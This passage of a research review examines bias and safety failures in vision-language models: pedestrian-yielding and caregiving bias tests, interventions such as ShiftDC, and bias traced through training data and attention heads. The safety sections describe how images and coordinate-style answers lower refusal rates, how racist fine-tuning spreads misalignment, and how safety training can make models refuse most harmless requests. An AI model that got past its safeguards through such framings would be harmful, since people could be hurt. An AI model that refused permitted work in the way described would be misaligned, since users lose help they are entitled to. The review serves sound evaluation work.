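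The smallest differences are less reliable. The 13 disability labels and the original text make 91 possible pairs, and Yoldas and colleagues mention no correction for testing so many. Their chi-square tests also treat the versions as independent, although all the versions describe the same scenes. A paired test would be more suitable because it counts how often a label changes the decision for a given scene.

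In the image test, the researchers could not change the pedestrian without changing the rest of the scene, so they relied on the models' own answers. They first asked each model whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether the car needed to stop for the pedestrian to cross safely. If the model answered yes to both, they asked it separately whether the car should stop and which groups the pedestrian probably belonged to.

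| Model | Median stopping rate | Main differences, by the model's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 30% | Women 35%, men 28% |
| SPHINX 13B | 15% | Black and Southeast Asian 20%; White, Hispanic and East Asian 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 8% | Lightest skin 7%, darkest skin 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 1% | Indian 50%, most other groups below 4% |

The researchers left out GPT-4o because it refused to guess people's characteristics. Neither test includes a model from 2026, and there are no FairYield results for GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

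The image results are much weaker evidence of bias. The models usually decided against stopping right after answering that the car needed to stop, so none of them is fit to drive. The group labels are also the models' own guesses. A model might guess "dark skin" more often in dark images, where it also has more trouble judging the situation, so the lighting could explain the difference for Qwen2.5-VL.

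The two tests can also give opposite results. Qwen-3 stopped less often for women than for men in the text test, while Qwen3-VL stopped more often for women in the image test. Developers can't assume that a bias found with written descriptions will appear in the same form with pictures.

### The comparison with human drivers

Yoldas and colleagues cite earlier US field studies of human drivers rather than testing drivers themselves. In one, by Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015), Black pedestrians waited 32 percent longer than White pedestrians for drivers to yield.

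Waiting times can be roughly converted into stopping rates. If every car stops with the same probability, the average number of cars until one stops is 1 divided by that probability. A 32 percent longer wait then corresponds to a stopping rate about 24 percent lower, for example 38 percent instead of 50 percent.

Qwen2.5-VL favored people with lighter skin, as the human drivers did. SPHINX showed the opposite bias, stopping twice as often for people it classified as Black as for people it classified as White. The evidence therefore does not show that these models generally copy human drivers. Even where a model's bias matches the drivers', it could come from other parts of the training data.

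### When a detection gap and a yielding gap combine

Let m be the share of people the detector misses and y the share of detected people for whom the car stops. The share of people for whom the car fails to stop is

risk = m + (1 − m) × (1 − y)

Suppose the detector misses 10 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, and the car stops for 90 percent of the people it detects in group A and 80 percent in group B. The table shows the results for 1,000 people in each group, and for group B if developers close only one of the gaps.

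| | Group A | Group B | B, detection gap closed | B, yielding gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 100 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Detected, but the car does not stop | 90 | 140 | 180 | 70 |
| Total | 190 | 440 | 280 | 370 |

The combined gap is 25 percentage points, less than the 30-point sum of the two gaps, because the decision about whether to stop applies only to people the car has detected. Closing the detection gap helps more in this example, but it also increases the number of people in group B whom the car detects and does not stop for from 140 to 180, because more of them reach the step at which the language model treats them differently.

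The formula is exact only if y comes from people the detector found. FairYield's text test describes every pedestrian correctly, but a real detector finds some people late or with low confidence, and a language model may be less likely to stop for them. A car also has many chances to detect someone as it approaches, so a miss in one frame does not necessarily lead to a collision. To measure the combined risk, a tester should run the whole system in a simulator, change only the pedestrian, and record how far away the car detects them and whether it stops in time.

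### Caregiving robots

Robots that look after people also have to decide how to treat someone they have detected. In *Encoding Inequity*, Korpan (2025) tested GPT-4o for this use with text prompts alone and no robot. Each prompt told the model that it was a caregiving robot for a certain kind of person, such as "a Bangladeshi person" or "a person with dementia". The model then described its characteristics, its responsibilities and a typical scenario. Korpan used 138 of these labels, plus one prompt without a label for comparison.

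| Label category | Words per answer | Words per sentence | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 750 | 16.7 | 0.153 |
| Disability | 732 | 16.8 | 0.125 |
| Gender, sex and sexuality | 715 | 18.6 | 0.145 |
| Race, ethnicity and nationality | 723 | 18.9 | 0.153 |

Sentences were significantly shorter for age and disability labels than for the other two categories. Answers about disability were also significantly less positive than those about age or race. Korpan interprets the simpler language as possibly paternalistic and the less positive answers as a sign of bias.

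Both differences may have more ordinary causes. A description of care for someone with a physical disability is likely to mention pain or difficulty, which can lower a sentiment score even if the care described is kind and competent. People also need different kinds of care, so the answers should not all be identical. Korpan appears to have collected only one answer per label, so the results don't show how much answers for the same label would vary between runs.

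The study shows that labels can change how GPT-4o describes care, but it does not show whether a robot would give worse care. A better test would set one task that should not depend on the person's group, such as bringing a glass of water when asked. The tester could give the robot counterfactual pairs of camera images, repeat each request several times, and compare how often the robot completes the task, how long it takes and whether it speaks respectfully.

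## Testing whether safety training holds when an image is attached

Developers train language models to decline requests for help with violence, fraud, self-harm and other dangers. Most of that safety training uses text. An image encoder adds tokens that the training never covered, so a model that declines a written request may help when part of the request is in a picture. It may also decline harmless requests because a picture looks alarming.

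Both failures matter for bias as well as safety. For example, a model may decline to say which person in a photograph looks like a criminal, but draw a box around someone when the user asks for coordinates.

### How an image could make a harmful request look safe

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* that an image shifts the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, so that a harmful request resembles a harmless one. Another possible cause is forgetting, since further training on images could weaken what the model learned about refusing, but they cite earlier studies in which the underlying language model lost very little of its caution.

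Researchers gave two older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, the same requests with either a picture or a written caption of it. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether a request is harmful. The probes were right about 90 percent of the time in the middle layers when requests came with captions, but only about 65 percent of the time when they came with pictures. When probes trained on requests with captions were applied to requests with pictures, they labelled about 95 percent of the harmless requests and 70 percent of the harmful ones as safe.

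The researchers also measured the direction of the shift:

- s = average activations for harmless captioned requests − average activations for harmful captioned requests
- m = activations with the picture − activations with the caption

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from −1 to 1. It was above 0.7 between m and s for harmful requests that the models answered and below 0.2 for those they declined. Even blank images moved the activations towards "safe".

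The proposed correction, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the shift that lies along s:

corrected activations = activations with the picture − ((m · s) / |s|²) × s

Suppose each activation had only two numbers and the first measured how safe a request looks, so s = (1, 0). If the caption gives (−2, 1) and the picture gives (1, 4), the shift from caption to picture is (3, 3). The correction subtracts (3, 0) from the picture's activation, leaving (−2, 4). The first number is now the same as with the caption, so the request looks just as unsafe, and the second number keeps its visual information.

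ShiftDC needs no retraining, but the model has to write a caption and process the request again. ShiftDC cut the share of harmful requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered from 69.3 to 39.7 percent when the pictures contained written text, and from 45.4 to 38.0 percent for ordinary generated pictures. The model's score on a general image test barely changed, from 30.5 to 30.4. Zou and colleagues counted every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, so some of these answers may have been useless rather than dangerous.

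The results support the idea that this direction affects refusal, but not that every picture weakens refusal. Before the correction, three of the five models tested answered fewer harmful requests with ordinary pictures than with text alone. Pictures of written text raised the share answered by 19 to 25 percentage points. The correction also depends on the caption. In the example, it sets the first number to the caption's value, so a caption that omits the hazard would leave the request looking safe.

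### Newer models refuse harmful words more reliably than harmful pictures

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on three kinds of request, each under eight image conditions. The table shows how often five of the models refused.

| Model | Harmful request, no image | Harmful request, blank image | Harmful request, harmful picture | Neutral request, harmful picture | Unrelated harmless request, harmful picture |
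|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.3% | 98.1% | 93.4% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 89.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 76.9% | 62.1% | 18.6% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 67.8% | 10.4% | 3.5% |

For seven of the ten models, adding a harmful picture to a harmful request changed the refusal rate by no more than five points. A blank image lowered refusals in six models and raised them in three, so the shift that Zou and colleagues found does not reliably make newer models less cautious.

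The models refused less often when only the picture was harmful. In the "neutral request" column, the user asked about the activity shown without naming it. Not every answer there is a failure, because the judge recorded only whether the model refused, not whether its answer was dangerous. But in the last column, a harmful picture made all ten models more likely to refuse an unrelated harmless request. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 41.6 percent of the time, up from 6.1 percent without a picture.

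Results from older models can also be out of date. The models Zou and colleagues tested were more likely to answer when harmful content appeared as written text in a picture than as an ordinary picture. With a neutral request, all ten newer models refused the written text more often than the ordinary picture.

### When two harmless parts are dangerous together

A photograph of a rooftop and a remark about what falling might feel like are each harmless alone, but someone who sends both may be considering suicide. A filter that checks the picture and the words separately would miss this.

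*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 8,187 real photographs, each paired with a sentence. Human annotators rated the photograph, the sentence and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content touched on a harmful subject without promoting it, as a history question might, and deserved a helpful answer.

The models then had to choose one of the three labels for each combination. When both parts and the combination were unsafe, they were right about 90 percent of the time. When both parts were safe but the combination was not, the five models compared in detail scored between about 20 and 55 percent. Random guessing would score 33 percent.

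In 34 percent of their errors on combinations, the models had labelled both parts correctly, so the mistake came from putting them together. The other two thirds involved an error about at least one part, so improving how models combine inputs would address only some of the failures.

When Palaskar and colleagues counted borderline cases as safe, the best models, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 74.6 out of 100. F1 penalises both missed hazards and false alarms. Human annotators scored 91, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own vote.

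### Where the hazard gets lost

A model may miss a combined hazard because it can't identify the dangerous object or because it doesn't use what it has identified. To separate these causes, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues built pairs of image-and-request prompts that differ as little as possible (*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, 2026). In 57 pairs, only one word of the request changes, for example from standing "behind" a cliff-edge railing to standing "beyond" it. In 60 others, only one small region of the image changes, for example when a traffic light turns red.

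For each image pair, the models judged whether the combination was safe and answered a factual question such as "Is the traffic light red?"

| Model | Factual question right for both images | Safety verdict right for both images | Unsafe images judged safe | Hazard identified in those images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 51 of 60 | 28 of 60 | 24 | 19 |
| InternVL3-8B | 48 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 39 | 30 |
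| Gemma 3 12B | 48 of 60 | 23 of 60 | 15 | 12 |

In 61 of the 78 cases in which a model judged an unsafe image to be safe, it could identify the hazard when asked. Two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Muse Glimmer 30B, did the same in 47 of 56 cases.

The researchers traced the loss by copying activations from the safe version of a pair into the model while it processed the unsafe version. They measured how much of the safe verdict this restored:

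recovery = (P after copying − P unsafe) / (P safe − P unsafe)

P is the probability that the model calls the combination safe. If P is 0.9 for the safe version, 0.1 for the unsafe version and 0.7 after copying, the recovery is 0.75. High recovery means that the copied activations contained the information the model used to reach its verdict.

In the early layers, that information was in the tokens for the changed region or word, and in the middle layers it was in the text tokens that followed. It reached the final token, which determines the answer, between 54 and 70 percent of the way through the model. When a model missed a hazard that it could identify, the changed region still contained the usual signal, but the text tokens after the image shifted only 9 to 20 percent as far towards "unsafe" as they did in correctly judged pairs.

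The models may have overlooked these hazards rather than noticed and ignored them, because only the factual question indicates what to look for. A person might also overlook a crack in a helmet until someone asked about it. This explanation is consistent with the measurements, which show less attention from the text after the image to the changed region in the missed cases.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues then increased the attention that this text paid to the image tokens pushing it most strongly towards "unsafe". On pairs they had not used to choose the settings, this recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards, compared with 18 for the best alternative. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it mainly on yes-or-no verdicts. Their diagnosis also differs from that of Zou and colleagues. If the warning never reaches the text, removing a push towards "safe" will not get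 it there.

### Asking for coordinates instead of words

Some multimodal models can answer by marking a point or a box on the image. Software can then click on that spot, or a robot can move towards it, so a harmful answer may lead directly to a harmful action.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, October 2026) compared refusals when models were asked to answer in words and in coordinates, using 15,401 matched pairs of requests. The two requests in a pair had the same image, question and harmful purpose, and differed only in the form of the answer. Of the pairs, 659 came from VLSU and combined a harmless image with a harmful purpose, 164 concerned physical danger from a robot, and 14,578 concerned social bias.

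The table shows refusal rates for the first two sets.

| Model | Direct harm, words | Direct harm, coordinates | Physical danger, words | Physical danger, coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.6% | 74.1% | 86.0% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.8% | 7.7% | 27.4% | 3.7% |
| Molmo2-8B | 45.3% | 1.6% | 39.6% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.0% | 9.7% | 45.7% | 4.9% |
| VisionReasoner-7B | 41.0% | 3.9% | 20.1% | 3.0% |
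| Average | 62.9% | 19.4% | 43.8% | 12.7% |

Every model refused less often when asked for coordinates. The average gap in refusal rates was 44 percentage points for direct harm and 31 for physical danger. These failures occurred with undisguised requests and unaltered images.

The scoring probably understates the gap, because an empty answer or a box on an irrelevant object counted as a refusal even if the model had failed to find the target. A bigger concern is that Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrote the requests for these two sets, judged all the answers and was also one of the models tested. It could have made the same judging errors across all the results, although such errors alone are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

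The coordinate format may also leave a model no obvious way to refuse. The researchers therefore told four of the models to decline dangerous requests and, in another version of the instruction, let them do so by returning dummy coordinates. With the dummy option, Qwen3-VL refused 39.5 percent of directly harmful requests when answering in coordinates, up from 9.7 percent but still far below its 98.5 percent when answering in words. The same instruction made it refuse 43.7 percent of related but harmless questions when answering in words, up from zero.

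### Pointing at people

The social-bias pairs came from BBQ-V, the set of ambiguous photographs of several people. A typical question asks which group in a street scene uses drugs, and nothing in the picture supports an answer. On average, the models declined 75.9 percent of these questions when asked to answer in words and 16.7 percent when asked to answer in coordinates. This 59-point gap was the largest in the study.

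| Model | Refused in words | Refused in coordinates | Refused in coordinates, with an instruction not to stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.9% | 40.9% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.4% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Molmo2-8B | 42.3% | 21.8% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.8% | 15.0% | 21.6% |
| VisionReasoner-7B | 86.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

Judged by their text alone, Claude, Qwen3-VL and VisionReasoner seem almost equally careful, but VisionReasoner pointed at someone almost every time. VisionReasoner also writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in 64.5 percent of cases that reasoning favored declining, so a tester could not tell from the reasoning what the model finally did.

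As with the adaptive test in *DeepBias*, these rates alone do not show whether a model favours one group. To measure stereotyping, a tester should record who is inside each box and compare the model's choices across matched scenes.

Shayegani and colleagues suspected that the gap arises because models learn to refuse in text, while the examples that teach them to point contain no refusals. They trained Qwen3-VL further on 120 refusals, most of them to requests for coordinates, along with 1,400 harmless requests and 1,548 ordinary pointing tasks. The refusal rate for coordinate requests rose to 96.5 percent for direct harm, 92.8 percent for social bias and 68.9 percent for physical danger, which the training did not cover. The model pointed as well as before, but on a separate test it refused 24.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 15.3 percent.

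When the safety examples asked only for answers in words, the refusal rate for answers in coordinates fell to between 0 and 3 percent, lower than before training. This supports the researchers' explanation, but that training set had only 20 refusals and still included all the ordinary pointing tasks, which may have taught the model always to point. Developers still have good reason to include training examples of refusals in every form of output the model can produce.

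### Harmful training on one subject can spread

Later training can also damage safety. For *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (February 2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it unrelated questions, and an AI judge scored the answers for misalignment (harmful or otherwise unacceptable behaviour) from 0 to 100.

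The original model scored 1.4 on questions with images. After training, it scored 70.7 with images and 41.2 with text alone. Training a much smaller set of added weights resulted in scores of 39.1 with images and 1.2 with text alone, so a text-only check would have missed nearly all of the damage in that case.

The two tests used different questions, so the image may not explain the whole difference in results. The training examples all contained images, which may have taught the model to behave badly mainly when it receives one. The training also changed weights in the image encoder, which have no effect on text-only questions. Asking the same questions with and without a relevant image, and repeating the experiment with text-only training, would help separate these causes.

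The scores are also based on the worst of three answers to each question, not a typical answer. Gulati and Raval report that a training set with only 10 percent harmful examples produced a score of 39.12 ± 1.51, but they give the same figures for the smaller set of added weights. One of the two results may be a copying error, so the effect of a small amount of harmful data needs to be tested again.

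Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples reduced the score from 70.7 to 40.8. Adjusting the activations while the model answered reduced the score to 50.4 at best. Neither method restored the original behaviour, so developers should repeat safety tests with images after any further training, including training meant to reduce bias.

### Running a matched test

A safety test can appear to measure whether a model understands image and text together when one of them alone gives away the answer. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, found such shortcuts in all five public test sets they examined. In three of them, simple colour statistics separated safe from unsafe examples with an AUC of 0.89 or higher. When they paired harmful and harmless requests with the same photographs, a probe that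 received a plain grey image instead of the photograph still reached 0.96, because the wording was enough to tell the requests apart.

They solved this by crossing two scenes with two requests:

| | "Describe this dish" | "How should I serve this dish?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Answer | Answer |
| Spoiled food | Answer | Warn the user |

The four test cases pair a picture of spoiled or fresh food with a request to describe it or serve it. The dangerous case is serving spoiled food, and recognizing it requires both the picture and the words. A rule that uses only one of them can pick out that case no more than half the time. A model should pass only if it handles all four cases correctly.

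A tester can build the rest of the comparison around such groups.

1. **Use an existing set of requests.** This avoids creating new harmful material. People should check that each request and image is harmful, or harmless, in the intended way.
2. **Give each request in matching forms.** Use the picture in one version and an accurate written description in another. Add a version with the description and a blank image, to separate the effect of the content from that of having any image at all.
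3. **Ask separately whether the model can identify the hazard.** Start with an open question about what the picture shows, because a direct question may give the hazard away.
4. **Test every form of answer the product uses.** This includes points, boxes and actions as well as words.
5. **Add a harmless twin for every harmful request.** Some twins should mention sensitive subjects, because easy questions rarely reveal excessive caution.
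6. **Count the pairs that change.** Record refusals, harmful answers and failures to understand separately.

Suppose a model refuses 180 of 200 harmful requests in words and 160 of the same requests with pictures. The totals alone do not show how many answers changed. If the model refused 25 requests only when they were in words and 5 only when they came with pictures, the coin-flip calculation used for pairs of edited photographs gives a p-value of about 0.0003.

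These results need to be reported with how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. *Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measured both for LLaVA-CoT after several kinds of safety training.

| Version | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 58.1% | 30.7% |
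| VLGuard | 0.5% | 97.4% |
| Think-in-Safety | 2.8% | 71.7% |
| Training examples written by LLaVA-CoT itself | 1.7% | 55.9% |

VLGuard has the best result in the first column, but it left the model almost unable to help with the harmless requests. Those requests were deliberately difficult, such as a shout of "Shoot!" with a picture of a basketball game, so refusal rates would be lower in ordinary use. Training on the model's own examples gave better results than Think-in-Safety in both columns, but the model still refused far more harmless requests than before.

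None of these studies tested GPT-6 or Gemini 4. If the pictures in a matched test show people, the harmless requests should include counterfactual pairs, with refusals reported for each group. An overall refusal rate would hide the bias of a model that helps a White man identify the tool in his hand but declines the same question when the man is Black.

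## Finding where a bias enters

Once a tester has measured a gap between groups, the developer needs to know which part of the system causes it, because the fix depends on the cause. If software cuts off part of what some users say, raising the text limit helps, but it will not remove a stereotype that an image encoder learned from its training pictures.

### What the training data contains

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million images from the web, each with its caption. Researchers have used it to train versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. Many multimodal models use a CLIP-style network as their image encoder, so a stereotype in such data could reach them too.

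In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in the collection by perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity. A detector drew 276.8 million boxes around people. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, in which gender is hard to make out, and kept 199.9 million. Three vision-language models labelled a sample of these boxes for gender. The researchers then trained a classifier on the boxes where all three models agreed and used it to label the rest. They labelled race or ethnicity in a similar way.

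Two people checked 648 of the images. The gender classifier never confused women with men, although it sometimes relied on clothing when a person was mostly hidden. The race labels were less certain. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.64 between the classifier and the checkers, and only 0.65 between the checkers themselves.

About 42 percent of the boxes show men and 35 percent show women. About 28 percent show White people, four times as many as show Black people, the next largest group. More than half have no clear race label. Girrbach and colleagues then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. Men appeared with these words 57 percent more often than expected from their share of the whole collection, Black people 51 percent more often and Middle Eastern people 206 percent more often. White and East Asian people each appeared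 with them 22 percent less often than expected. Leaving out neutral captions, 33 percent of captions for images showing men were negative in tone, compared with 21 percent for images showing women.

These counts show which people appear with which words, but not how the captions describe those people. A caption with the word "arrest" may belong to a photograph of a police officer. The word list also includes "battery", which in web captions often means the electrical kind. A model trained on such pairs may still link the word to the people pictured, regardless of how the word was used.

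### How well the data predicts a model's bias

The researchers also tested whether counts from the data predict the bias of models. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they found the captions containing the word and calculated

data bias = images showing only women / images showing only women or only men

For CLIP, the researchers measured how much closer the word was to photographs of women than to photographs of men in the model's internal space. For Stable Diffusion, an image generator, they generated pictures of each category and calculated the share that showed women. They then fitted a straight line predicting model bias from data bias and calculated R², the share of the variation in model bias between categories that the line accounts for.

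R² was between 0.57 and 0.71 for CLIP, depending on which photographs represented women and men, and about 0.64 for two versions of Stable Diffusion. Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results as predicting 60 to 70 percent of the models' gender bias. The results for race were inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with people who were not White.

The R² of a fit like this measures how well the data predicts which categories lean towards women or men, not how much bias the model adds. It therefore doesn't show that the data causes 60 to 70 percent of the bias and the model the rest. Suppose women appear in 40, 50 and 60 percent of the training images for three jobs, and in 20, 50 and 80 percent of a generator's pictures. The line fits perfectly, so R² is 1, but the generator's percentages for the first and third jobs are three times as far from an even split as those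 in the training data.

The fit also does not prove that the counted images caused the models' bias. Developers trained the two versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of a different, larger collection, LAION-5B, yet the counts from LAION-400M predicted their bias about as well as they predicted CLIP's. Counts from any large collection that reflects the same stereotypes might have predicted it as well. The measurements may also share errors, since one family of vision-language models helped label both the training images and the generated ones. If those models tend to label surgeons as men when their gender isn't visible, the data and the generator will both look more biased than they are, although the human check suggests this effect is small.

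A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on the original data and one on a version in which women and men appear equally often with each category, and compare their bias. Girrbach and colleagues did not do this because it would require training CLIP from scratch. Their result is still the best available reason to suspect the training data first when an encoder links a job to a gender.

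### Female associations that fade before the answer

Training data can explain why an association exists, but not how the model uses it. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) intervened on the components of a vision-language model and found that the image component contributed more to gender bias than the text or fusion components. Newer work traces such associations layer by layer.

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated pictures of people at work whose gender can't be seen, for example because they face away. They showed 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations to four open models from 2024 and early 2025. When asked to describe the person, three of the models almost never mentioned a gender. The researchers then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?"

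To compare these guesses with the models' activations, they scored each image token. They converted the token's activations into the form the model uses for words and found the 20 closest words in a list that was half female ("mother", "girl") and half male ("father", "boy"). The score is

score = (female words − male words) / 20

A token whose neighbours include 14 female and 6 male words scores 0.4. An image's score is the average over the 5 percent of tokens that lean most strongly in either direction.

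| Occupation | Women among US workers | Guessed "male", range across four models | Leaning in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | Male |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98% | Male |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% | Female |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% | Female |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% | Female |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% | Female |

For florists and hairdressers, the activations leaned female, but the models usually answered "male". The female leaning peaked in the middle layers and dropped sharply towards the end of the network, in several cases becoming male. Male leanings lasted to the final layer and mostly grew. No occupation leaned male in the activations and female in the answers.

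Marin-Llobet and colleagues looked for the source of this pattern. A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training showed a milder form of the same collapse, so later training probably strengthened the pattern rather than created it. When the model received only the name of a female-stereotyped occupation, without a picture, the female leaning grew towards the final layers instead of fading. The colour of clothing also affected the leaning. Changing a construction worker's hat to pink roughly halved the male leaning, and pink scrubs more than doubled a nurse's female leaning compared with blue ones.

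The word "suppress" in the title could wrongly suggest that the models knew the florist was a woman and hid it. Nothing in the picture shows the person's gender, so leaning towards "female" is a stereotype too. The right answer would be "I can't tell", but the question did not offer that option.

A general shift towards male could also explain the layer curves, and it is a simpler explanation than a filter that removes only female associations. Suppose positive scores lean female, and nurses score +60, florists +30 and firefighters −40 in the middle layers. If the later layers move every score 35 points towards male, nurses end at +25, florists at −5 and firefighters at −75. This matches the published pattern without singling out female associations. The researchers suggest that models assume by default that an unidentified worker is a man, which fits a general shift at least as well as a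 filter. A tester could distinguish the two by checking whether the gap between nurses and florists shrinks in the later layers, as it would under a filter that weakens female leanings but not under a general shift.

Late layers can also override what a picture shows when gender is not involved. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures in which the number of something differed from the familiar one. In about half the cases where a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the familiar number, a probe on an earlier layer had found the correct number with high confidence. The male default may be one example of a wider tendency to give the expected answer.

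### Reading a signal and changing it

The word score and a probe both read activations, so they can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes. In the tests of missed hazards, for example, researchers copied activations from the safe version of a prompt into the unsafe one.

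A probe can read a signal in a model's activations even when that signal has little or no effect on the model's answers. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) asked models which of four shapes in one picture matched a marked shape in another. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41 percent of the time, while a probe on the activations it used to produce its answer was right 64 percent of the time. When Zhang removed the signal the probe was reading, or made it two or four times as strong, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

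Another intervention in the same study targeted attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Zhang identified 16 to 32 heads that compare the two pictures. Scrambling their attention patterns cut accuracy by 15 to 32 points on tasks that required finding the same shape or the same point, while scrambling those of other heads cut it by at most 7.

A model can also contain demographic information that barely affects its answers. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied how Mistral-7B, a text-only model, predicts the survey answers of groups such as young Democrats. A probe on a single attention head came 21 to 31 percent closer to the real survey results than the model's own answers did. But replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2 percent of their average error. So for this task, finding that a probe can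 read someone's politics from the model would not mean that its answers are strongly biased.

In the first of two interventions, Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed a "gender direction" from the image tokens at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL. The share of nurses the model called female dropped from 65 to 30 percent, and the share of preschool teachers from 60 to 40 percent. With 20 pictures per occupation, the drops amount to seven and four pictures. The share of firefighters called female stayed at zero. The researchers take this as a sign that the direction carries female rather than male associations, but the share could not have fallen any lower.

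The second intervention is more convincing because it had a control. It added a female direction in the middle layers for three occupations that Qwen2-VL usually called male. The model's share of "female" answers rose from about 22 to 100 percent, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. Gender information in the middle layers can therefore influence the answer. Neither intervention shows which later component produces the male default, and turning every answer into "female" does not correct the bias.

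*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) looks for gender bias in individual attention heads. The CLIP model in the study labelled 78 percent of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39 percent of male doctors. The researchers chose four of the encoder's 384 heads that seemed to respond to gender and replaced each one's output with its average over all images, so that it no longer varied from image to image. A measure of how strongly the predicted job depended on gender fell from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose by 0.4 points. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers did not have this effect.

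That is a reduction of only 5 percent, so most of the bias must come from elsewhere in the model. Even that figure is probably too high, because Yasser and colleagues chose the cut-offs for selecting heads by trying 2,400 combinations on the same images they used to measure the result. The same search worked less well for age, perhaps because the encoder spreads that information over more components. Developers may therefore be unable to trace every bias to a specific part of a model.

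### A moderation classifier, tested at three stages

An audit from November 2026 shows how much the answer depends on where a tester looks. The audited system, MTikGuard, sorts TikTok videos into safe content, adult content, harmful content and suicide. Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *MTikGuard System*, present it as a university research project, not TikTok's own moderation tool. It processes a video in these steps:

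1. One encoder processes frames from the video.
2. A speech recogniser writes a transcript, and other software reads any text on the screen.
3. The software joins the transcript and the on-screen text and cuts the result off after 64 word pieces, which are this system's text tokens.
4. A second encoder processes the remaining text.
5. A fusion network combines the two encoders' outputs and chooses a label.

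In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) rebuilt and retrained the system because the processed data behind the original is not public. They used a smaller speech recogniser than the original did. They compared clips by language, counting any label other than "safe" as a flag. Of the 790 test clips, 482 are in Vietnamese and 234 are in English. The software could not confidently identify a language for the other 74.

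At the decision, the largest difference in false positives was 7.97 percentage points, between clips with no identified language and English ones.

| Language | Safe clips | Wrongly flagged | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 142 | 14 | 9.9% | 6.0–15.9% |
| English | 46 | 4 | 8.7% | 3.4–20.3% |
| Not identified | 12 | 2 | 16.7% | 4.7–44.8% |

That gap is based on 58 clips, and chance could easily produce it (p = 0.59). If the system had wrongly flagged one of the 12 clips instead of two, the rate would have been 8.3 percent, slightly below the English rate. Subasi and Chudziak calculate that a test this small would be likely to detect a difference only if the true rate for unidentified clips were 45 to 50 percent. A tester would need roughly 300 safe clips in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points.

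So the result is not evidence of bias or fairness. Even a significant gap would be hard to interpret, because the "not identified" clips don't represent a language community and may contain only music or a mixture of languages. The difference between Vietnamese and English, the two groups a fairness claim would be about, was 1.2 points.

The researchers trained probes to identify a clip's language group from each encoder's output. They compared each probe's F1 score, averaged over the three groups, with its score when they shuffled the group labels. The text probe scored 0.71, against 0.30 with shuffled labels. The video probe scored 0.34, against 0.33 with shuffled labels.

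A simple probe can therefore easily detect the language from the text branch but not from the video branch. The text result is expected, because the text encoder receives Vietnamese or English words and could hardly process them without representing the difference. It becomes a fairness problem only if the classifier treats the same content differently in the two languages. A tester could check this by replacing Vietnamese transcripts with careful English translations, keeping the video the same, and counting how many decisions change.

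### Why the gap vanished without the video

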